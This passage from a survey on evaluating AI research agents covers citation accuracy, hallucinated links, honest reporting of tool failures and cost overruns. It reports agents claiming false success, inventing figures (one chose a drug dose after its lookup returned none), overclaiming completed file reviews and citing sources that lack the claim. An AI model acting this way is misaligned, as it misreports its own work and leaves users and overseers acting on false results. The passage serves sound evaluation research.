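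| What the orchestrator writes | Error |
|---|---|
| The repair cost €5 million, citing the accounts | Hallucination |
| Rust caused the closure | Uncited input reliance |
| The repair cost €4.2 million, with no citation | Uncited output |
| The bridge reopened in 2019 after a €4.2 million repair, citing only the accounts | Insufficient citations |

The test stops at the first error it finds, so a hallucinated sentence without a citation counts only as a hallucination. Here, a hallucination is an unsupported claim, which could still be true.

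To explain the errors in a final report, Hirsch and colleagues start with the sentences that their citations fail to support. They first test the agent that wrote the report. If it made no error of its own, they test the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue backward until they find an error or reach an original web page.

They applied the method to three open-source systems that led the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026, using 20 of its tasks:

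| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Orchestrator's error rate on sampled sentences | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of final-report errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Share of final-report errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

The three systems need different fixes. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that doesn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on overall quality. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of its internal notes, which readers can't look up. In AI-Q, most of the orchestrator's errors were losing citations or relying on notes that had none, and 30% were hallucinations.

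The 84.7% figure needs careful interpretation because AI-Q's note-writing agent made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, more than twice the orchestrator's rate. The mismatch arises partly because many notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the note-writer invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the failure entirely to the orchestrator. Repairing the orchestrator would therefore expose some errors that began earlier, which is another case of one fault masking another.

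### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator snippets from single web pages instead of the notes, because the agent that extracts those snippets made errors in only 3.8% of cases. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". They tested each change separately on 50 tasks.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
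|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With snippets | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the report's quality score. But each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, and changing the set of tasks moved the score by as much as either change did, since the original system scored 58.7% on the 20 tasks and 64.5% on the 50. Because both versions ran on the same 50 tasks, a task-by-task comparison could show more reliably than the published averages whether the gain is real.

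With the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell to 77.0%, while the note-writer's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The tracing method should produce this shift when the orchestrator makes fewer errors and more of the earlier errors become visible.

The labels are useful but far from perfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two human annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.71, so some of these cases are hard for people too. Hirsch and colleagues did not repeat this check on the other two systems, whose errors were quite different. They also left tables out of the citation analysis.

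### Addresses that do not exist

A citation can fail simply because its web address doesn't work, which leaves no page to check the statement against. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses in existing answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. When an address didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't, meaning that the address probably never existed.

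| System | Addresses | Not working | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Across ten systems, 3% to 13% of addresses were hallucinated. Hallucinated addresses and stale links need different fixes. A stale link suggests that the agent found a real page through an outdated index, so a fresher index would help. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, which suggests that it wrote its bad addresses without retrieving anything.

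Taken together, the two deep research agents invented addresses about twice as often as the eight simpler systems (10.7% against 4.8%). Most of the difference comes from Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems, so the result is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete. A real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated once the page disappears, which pushes the rate up.

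A simple check removes most of these links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests a link and searches the archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

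A working address shows only that a page exists, so the support test is still necessary. A reviewer who has the trajectory can also reject any address that no tool returned during the run. Hirsch and colleagues use this stricter rule to filter out hallucinated addresses without an archive.

### Pages that a checker cannot read

Some URLs open in a browser but fail when a program requests them. Rao and colleagues automatically checked the URLs that models gave for a larger set of questions from 32 academic fields. Depending on the model, requests were refused for 6.6% to 17.0% of the URLs, mostly at academic publishers. When the researchers opened a sample of the refused pages in a browser, almost all were live.

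How a checker treats such pages can change the score considerably. Suppose that two of the six supporting pages in the first bridge report are behind a paywall. Recall falls from 60% to 40% if the checker counts them as unsupportive, or to 50% (4/8) if it sets those two statements aside. An agent that relies on journals would then score worse than one that relies on blogs, even if both cite accurately. Reporting unreadable pages separately avoids this penalty.

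Pages can also change after the run. The council could correct its accounts a month later, and a checker that fetched them after that would mark a correctly copied figure as unsupported. Hirsch and colleagues avoid both problems by using the page text saved in the run's log. This shows whether the agent represented its source correctly at the time, but a reader who follows the link today may still be unable to confirm the claim. Outside testers often have no log and must fetch the pages again.

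### Citations added afterwards

An agent can also write its answer first and look for sources later. Gao and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT in 2023. In one condition, the model answered from five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

| | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
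|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Adding citations afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The answers were almost equally correct, but most of the added citations did not support their sentences. The model was an early one and the matching was crude, so a current agent that searches for each claim would probably do much better.

Even with better matching, a citation can pass every test in the procedure above when the agent didn't get the claim from the cited source. For example, the agent may remember that the repair cost €4.2 million, write it down and only then find the accounts. Readers can check the claim, which is the main purpose of a citation, but they may wrongly assume that the agent based its answer on the accounts. An agent that looks only for pages that agree with what it has written may also overlook pages that disagree. Evaluators can't tell this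 from the finished report, but the trajectory can show whether the agent opened the accounts before or after it first wrote the figure.

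## Does the agent report truthfully what its tools did?

Tools often fail in ordinary ways. A page times out, or a database rejects a change. The agent then has to tell the user something, and a false report can turn one failure into two. Suppose the user asks the agent to find the repair cost of the town bridge and save it in a database of local bridges. The page with the council's accounts times out on every attempt, so the agent never sees the correct figure of €4.2 million. The run could end in any of these ways:

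| Ending | The agent's final message | Cost in the database | What the user probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | "The accounts page kept timing out, so I saved nothing" | None | Tries again or phones the council |
| False success | "I have saved the repair cost" | None | Nothing, because the job seems done |
| Invented value | "The accounts give the cost as €3.9 million" | €3.9 million | Uses the wrong figure |

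A benchmark that compares the database with the correct one marks all three runs as failed, so an agent that always admits its failures can have the same success rate as one that never does. A corrupt success is the reverse case, in which the run passes despite a fault. The last two endings can occur together if the agent invents a figure and then reports that the job is done.

An invented value is a kind of unsupported claim, so a checker can find it by comparing the agent's message with the record of the run.

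### How common is false success?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Eight models on a public leaderboard produced the runs, and 1,730 of the runs failed. A program searched the agent's closing message in each failed run. It counted phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed" as signs of an honest failure. If a message contained both kinds or neither, the program labelled the run ambiguous.

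| Tasks | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The program found 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. On the retail tasks, roughly one run in ten ended with the customer wrongly believing that the agent had dealt with the request.

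In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system, so it is more likely to notice a false report during the conversation. That may explain the 3%, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this and its tasks differ from the rest in other ways.

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

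The phrase rule does not compare the agent's claim with its tool calls. If an agent changes the right booking but charges the wrong fee, the run fails, and the rule labels it a false success because the agent said, truthfully, "your booking has been changed". Such mislabelling is probably too rare to undermine the result, since a person who read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes confirmed 92. The check left out the ambiguous runs, some of which may also be false successes.

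Advani found the same behaviour on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The agent ends a run there by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report, the agent claimed success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all very old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never reported a failure.

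### Why did LLM judges miss it?

A company that wants to catch false successes usually has no reference answer for a customer's request, so it might ask an LLM judge to read each run. Advani tested five judge models on about 300 runs, with several versions of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance:

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Whole run and task specification |
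|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when it received the specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken.

When judges compared false successes with honest failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. All of these runs had failed, but the judges usually gave better marks to agents that claimed success than to agents that admitted failure. Advani attributes this to judges taking confident language as evidence of success.

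Removing every message the agent wrote barely changed the scores, so confident language can't be the whole explanation, and these judges were also poor at telling from the tool calls alone whether the task was done. They are older models, and a current one might do better.

A much simpler program did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learns from labelled examples which of them predict a false success. A small neural network trained for the same purpose also scored 0.83.

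This result could be circular. The labels come from phrases in the closing message, so a program that counts phrases might simply rediscover the labelling rule. Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
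- On AppWorld, where the labels come from the database and the program sees only the sequence of tool calls, it reached 0.95 on unseen tasks.

The first control is weaker than it looks because it used a random split, in which the same task can appear in both training and testing. A program can then do well by recognising tasks that agents usually fail. The AppWorld control avoids both problems, but it tests whether a program can separate false successes from honest failures. That is easier than finding false successes among runs that mostly succeeded, which is what a company has to do.

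The paper also reports that if reviewers read the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the word-counting program finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These two figures are not comparable. The published precision (the share of flagged runs that really are false successes) was 50% for the program and 58% for the judge. The share of false successes in each test set must therefore have been

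program: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 = 7%

judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 = 45%

In a set where 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence that the program ranks runs more accurately.

It would still need retraining for each use. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were also false alarms. For important decisions, a person or a judge with its own tools has to check the database directly.

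### What if the agent can see that the tool failed?

Leaderboard runs don't show whether an agent detected a failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty with 100 tasks, each consisting of a user's request and a tool result that plainly reports a failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test. The model only has to write the reply. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 replies.

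The baseline instructions were to reply accurately and helpfully. The second set added that the model should not claim anything it had not observed and should disclose the limitation. The third required a structured report with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of replies | Baseline | Plain instruction | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
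| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The structured report worked for every model, keeping false success between 0% and 2%. The plain instruction was less dependable, cutting the rate from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. The structured report changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

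The 22.8% rate overstates what to expect from ordinary requests. One fifth of the tasks made the model choose between fixed answers, and another fifth asked it to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, the false success rate was 85.0% on the forced choices and close to zero on neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that hinted at an expected answer. Forced choices therefore account for 17 percentage points of those models' overall rate of 28.5%.

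Fixing the failed result in advance means that every model faces the same failure and the labeller knows exactly which evidence is missing. A difference in results between two sets of instructions can't come from one agent having chosen a better tool. But the method also leaves out much of what agents do, since they can't try again, look for another source or overlook the failure in a long run. And because every tool fails, the benchmark can't test whether the structured report makes agents deny real successes.

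The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Zhu and colleagues do not report that a second labeller checked them, and a labeller would have known from the four fields which replies came from the structured condition.

### What if the tool hides the failure?

Many tools return a normal status with unusable data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 1,024 items in 16 invented company systems, such as banking and stock control. The model has to call a tool to answer, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying doesn't help.

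Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". An LLM judge gives the reply one of four labels:

- **Honest report:** the service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the agent says it isn't able to look up balances, although the tool exists for that purpose.
- **Hedged answer:** the balance appears to be "#Zx!!", but this may be corrupted.
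- **Fabrication:** the balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is "#Zx!!", with no warning.

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications count as dishonest. The main results cover the 688 items that ask for something the tool is supposed to provide, because on the others a refusal may be truthful. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of them under a typical company prompt, which told it to base its answer on the tool's result. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed:

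| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The zeros are consistent with the near-zero rates that Zhu and colleagues found on neutral requests. When an error is explicit and the user applies no pressure, models nearly always report it. The high rates at the top of the table should be interpreted more cautiously, because an agent that repeats "#Zx!!" counts the same as one that makes up $4,182.30. The user can see that the first answer is wrong but may act on the second.

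Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by instructing the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Telling the model to check the result, but not to write such a line, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. They conclude that models need an explicit way to report failure. But none of the tools in their benchmark work, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score.

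A status line also can't help if the agent doesn't notice the failure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into 24 longer tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be due to chance. Telling the models to check every result made no difference. When a wrong number is in the right format, the agent often has nothing to check it against.

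Checking only the final state of the system would miss many of these errors. The wrong values changed what agents told users, but the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other.

In other cases the agent notices the problem and answers anyway. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a run in which the log contained "Dose found: None", and the agent then chose a specific dose of a blood thinner and added a plausible explanation.

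It isn't always clear what counts as an honest report. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models empty or malformed results with a success code and classed 56.6% of the replies as fabrications. Many of those replies said that no records existed. That is a reasonable conclusion when a tool returns an empty list with a success code, and the better fix is to make the tool return an error when it fails.

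### Silent failures in real tools

The experiments above used deliberately inserted faults. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They define a failure as silent when the tool call appears to work, the result is not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets any sign of the problem.

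An agent in ToolUniverse reaches a scientific database through a wrapper, a small piece of code that translates between the agent and the database's API, the interface that answers requests from software. Either the API or the wrapper can leave out information. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to be active against microbes, but its API omits this. ClinVar's API marks which submissions contributed to a genetic variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops the mark.

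The researchers used a language model to compare each layer's documentation and suggest possible failures, then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand. They confirmed 91 failures, including 52 that arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The agent was rarely the source, but it often presented a partial result as complete.

These numbers don't measure how often such tools fail in normal use, because the test cases targeted suspected faults. Comparing documentation also finds missing fields much more easily than errors in an agent's reasoning, which helps explain why so few failures began with the agent.

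Checking an agent's report against its tool results can miss errors when a tool fails without reporting an error. If the accounts tool returned only the first page of the bridge's costs and the agent reported that page's total as the full cost, the report would match the record of the run but give the user the wrong cost. An evaluator could find the mistake only by comparing the report with the full accounts.

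### False reports when no tool failed

An agent can also report the result of a call that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found such reports in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on which of 13 older models was tested. The harness was largely responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model got no tool result, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with another interface.

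A weak scorer can give credit for invented results. The benchmark's reference answers described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an invented forecast could pass by naming the right city. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% against these reference answers. When Gurram instead compared the tool calls, their inputs and the reported values with the correct ones, the same runs scored 5.6%.

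Newer agents make false reports about their work even when every tool works. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by having them review collections of files that fit within their context windows. A program then checked which files each agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

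In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to cover at least one file. An LLM judge compared the final report with the list of covered files. The agent claimed a full review in 409 of the incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents covered more files when they had to divide the work among subagents, but at least 83% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

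Smyth and colleagues used only five review tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews rather than to agent work in general. They may be too low for such reviews, because in nearly a fifth of the runs counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

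## What did the run cost, and did it exceed its limits?

An agent can find the right pages, cite them and report honestly on its work, and still cost more than the answer was worth. Evaluators usually track tokens, money, time and tool calls. None of these can substitute for another, since an agent may read an enormous amount of text in a few tool calls, and a cheap run may take hours.

Tokens add up faster than the length of a conversation suggests, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose the instructions for the bridge task take 2,000 tokens, and each tool call with its result adds 3,000. The model runs five times, four times to request a tool and once to answer, so it reads

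2,000 + 5,000 + 8,000 + 11,000 + 14,000 = 40,000 tokens

although the final history is only 14,000 tokens long.

Providers charge the most per token for text a model writes and the least for cached input, which is text the model processed at an earlier step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks. They broke down the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached input was the largest cost at every stage of the work because there was so much of it.

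Tools can also charge a fee. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combine both kinds of spending in one figure:

cost = token charges + Σ (calls to tool i × price per call of tool i)

This formula leaves out the user's time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) assigned a monetary value to the time users spend waiting for coding agents, and found that waiting made up 48% to 95% of the full cost.

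### Three kinds of excess

Spending too much can mean different things, and only some of them break a limit. On the bridge task, where the user allows ten tool calls:

| Kind | Example | Limit exceeded? | Answer delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency | The agent answers after nine calls when four were enough | No | Yes |
| Exhausted cap | The harness stops the agent after ten calls, before it has answered | No | No |
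| Overrun | The agent answers after twelve calls, because nothing enforced the limit | Yes | Yes |

A test that checks only the answer will pass an inefficient run, or one that exceeds its limits, if the answer is right. A run that exceeds its limits can also end without an answer.

Inefficiency is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody knows the least a task could have cost. One way around this is to compare only successful runs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* made this comparison across effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. For all five models tested, the average cost of the tasks a model solved at every setting rose with each step up in effort. It rose almost fourteenfold for GPT-5.6-luna, though that model solved only 4 of the 113 tasks at every setting. For GLM-5.2, it rose 44% from "high" to "max". The extra spending didn't raise the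 success rate on these tasks, although it may have improved the code in ways the tests don't measure.

### How a run exceeds an enforced limit

A harness that checks its limits only between calls can still let a run exceed them. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) describes a chip-design benchmark in which agents repair eight existing circuits under limits on tokens, time and tool calls. The harness checked these limits before each model call and after each tool call, but it never interrupted a call, so a long one could exceed a limit before the next check.

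When Bhadra audited the 56 runs, 31 had exceeded their token budget, one of them by 24,652 tokens. Two mistakes had made the overshoot worse. The harness allowed the model to write as many tokens as the budget had left, and reserved nothing for the text the model had to read first. Suppose a run has used 140,000 of 150,000 tokens and its history is 12,000 tokens long. The harness lets the model write up to 10,000 more, so the run can end at

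140,000 + 12,000 + 10,000 = 162,000 tokens

The harness also skipped the final check when the agent declared itself finished. As a result, one GPT-5 run used 155,657 tokens, over its limit of 150,000, but the record showed no overrun. That run was GPT-5's only success on the eight tasks, so GPT-5 would have had no successes if only runs within budget counted.

Bhadra has since changed the harness to reserve tokens for the input before each call and check the total afterward, but did not repeat the runs. Because the reservation relies on an estimate, a run can still exceed its limit if the estimate is too low. An estimate that is too high makes the harness block calls that would have stayed within the limit.

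Whether a run stays within its budget also depends on what the limit counts. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gave several common agent frameworks the same runaway task and a limit of about half a cent. Frameworks that limited the number of calls spent up to fourteen times that amount, because they did not limit the size of each call. Tools that tracked spending only after each call returned let one call exceed the limit before they stopped the run. Khan's solution, a library for the Rust programming language, refuses a call before it is made if its estimated cost does not fit the budget, and by default it sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost.

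### Overruns in practice

Khan also collected reports of overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The catalogue has 63 confirmed incidents and 47 supporting entries, which are mostly requests for a spending limit or admissions by developers that one was missing. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days using Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of the incidents were not strictly overruns, because the framework had no spending limit to exceed.

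Two people independently sorted the entries into four types: fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers and feature requests. They agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.837. The distinction between unfixed bugs and feature requests was the least certain, so the count of 63 could change slightly if someone else sorted the entries.

They agreed much less on how the overruns came about, with a kappa of only 0.44. Khan sorts the mechanisms into eight groups, including repeated retries (the largest, with 27 of the 110 entries), poor cost tracking, growing contexts and the lack of any limit. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call, resends a longer history each time and has no spending limit fits three of these groups, so two careful people can easily classify it differently. Khan therefore treats the groups as exploratory.

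The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a report of excessive spending, then searched their trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. In a separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without those search terms, Khan found candidate cases in 12. This is the number of projects with at least one report, not the number of runs that went wrong, and only one person did the labelling. Khan adds that nobody prevented the overrun before a user had paid in any catalogued case, but that would be true of a collection of reported overruns however often prevention works.

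### Running out without an answer

A spending cap that always holds protects the user's money but can leave the user with no results. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with very large, repetitive jobs, such as judging how well 2.6 million products match shoppers' searches. Asking a strong model about every item would cost thousands of dollars, so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a small program or a small trained model, and use it to write an answer for every item to a file. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with each cached input token counted as a tenth of a token and each output token as two.

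Ten models attempted three jobs twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents knew the harness would stop them at the limit, and they had a tool that showed how many tokens were left. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that it should watch its budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through separate calls to the model, and soon ran out of tokens.

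The other 13 capped runs left a file to score. The harness scores whatever is there when it stops a run, so an agent that saves a rough answer early and improves it later will still have something to score if it is stopped.

To see how much the cap had hurt results, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 stopped runs without stopping them at the limit. Some results improved greatly. In detecting AI-written text, for example, Claude Opus 5's average AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.929. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell below the range the same model reached when it answered a sample of items one by one, compared with 48 before. Part of any gain may also be luck, because the stopped runs got a second try.

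Using few tokens was no sign of good judgement either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one input file, saw the first 49 lines and ignored a notice that the output was cut off. It answered 49 of the millions of items and reported the job complete with about 4.95 million tokens unused.

Caps on a single response can have the same effect. In the part of GateTruth where models write circuits from a description, Bhadra first allowed 4,096 output tokens per response. GPT-5 produced no usable code on 22 of 60 tasks and came fifth of seven models. With 16,384 tokens, it produced code on every task, solved 43 instead of 28, and came first. The hosted models and parts of the scoring software may also have changed in the eight days between the runs, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the scores of the four models that had never hit the smaller cap barely changed, so the cap is the most likely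 explanation. The original ranking alone would have made GPT-5's long reasoning look like a lack of skill.

### Cost per solved task

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 at an average cost of $0.40 and fails 40 at an average of $1.50. The user pays for all of them:

cost per solved task = (60 × $0.40 + 40 × $1.50) / 60 = $84 / 60 = $1.40

Counting only the solved runs gives $0.40, less than a third of the true figure, because the failed runs account for $60 of the $84 spent.

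*Efficient Agents* (2025) uses an equivalent measure, cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate. Here that is $0.84 / 0.60, again $1.40. The paper defines the result as the expected cost of a correct solution to a problem. That definition may not fit a whole benchmark, because the 40 failures may be tasks the agent can never solve, no matter how many attempts it makes. The figure also assumes that telling solved tasks from failed ones costs nothing.

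Failed runs tend to use more resources than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), they took 2.77 times as many steps, lasted 4.07 times as long and cost 1.27 times as much. GPT-5-nano, the model with the lowest price per token, made the most calls and took the longest, averaging 144 minutes per task. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task.

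Harder tasks could explain much of this, since they cost more to run and agents fail them more often. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, partly allowed for that by comparing coding runs at the same stage of a long project. Failing runs still wrote 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as passing runs. But an agent's earlier mistakes may have made its later work harder, so Shen and colleagues do not claim that the extra tokens caused the failures or the reverse. Some agents also use few tokens when they fail. Llama 4 Maverick solved none of GateTruth's repair tasks and used a median of 1,108 tokens, apparently because it gave up almost at once.

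*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) argues that an average over completed and failed runs describes neither, so it reports their costs separately. In its test on one software task, the median number of tokens read was 181,806 for failed runs and 81,510 for completed runs. Separate figures show how much a team could save by stopping failed runs sooner. But a user choosing between agents has to pay for both kinds of run, so an evaluation should report the combined figure too.

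### Success at each budget

A single cost per solved task depends on the cap under which the agent ran. A curve shows the whole range. For each budget x, it gives the share of runs that passed and cost no more than x:

S(x) = runs that passed at a cost of at most x / all runs

Suppose that of the 60 solved runs above, 40 cost $0.20, 15 cost $0.60 and 5 cost $1.40, and that every failed run cost $1.50. If the harness stops each run exactly at its cap, the results are:

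| Cap per run | Solved | Total spent | Cost per solved task | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 40 | $20 | $0.50 | – |
| $0.60 | 55 | $44 | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| $1.50 | 60 | $84 | $1.40 | $8.00 |

The last column is the most useful for setting a cap. Raising the cap from $0.60 to $1.50 solves five more tasks at $8 each, which is sensible only if a solved task is worth at least $8.

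*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) plots security agents' success rates against their cost budgets. The researchers ran each agent once under a high cap and counted any run that hit it as failed. They then used the records to work out which runs would have succeeded under lower caps, which avoided repeating the test at every budget. This method is valid because the agents did not know their budget, so a lower cap would not have changed what they did before reaching it. An agent that can see its budget might plan differently, in which case the records from a high-cap run would give the wrong curve.

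On 39 security puzzles, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1% of the time with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. The published costs per solved puzzle are almost certainly about three times too high, because they divide the spending on all three attempts at each puzzle by the number of puzzles solved, averaged over those attempts. If the spending totals covered only one attempt per puzzle, DeepSeek v4 Pro would have averaged at least $1.65 per puzzle under a cap of $0.75. When all three attempts are counted for both spending and successes, DeepSeek v4 Flash spent about $0.34 per success under the lower cap, and each additional success under the higher cap cost about $1.50.

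The same results show why cost per solved task should always be reported with the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle of any model that solved at least one, but it succeeded on only 9.4% of attempts. In most of the others it refused the task, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

### How far can anyone predict the cost?

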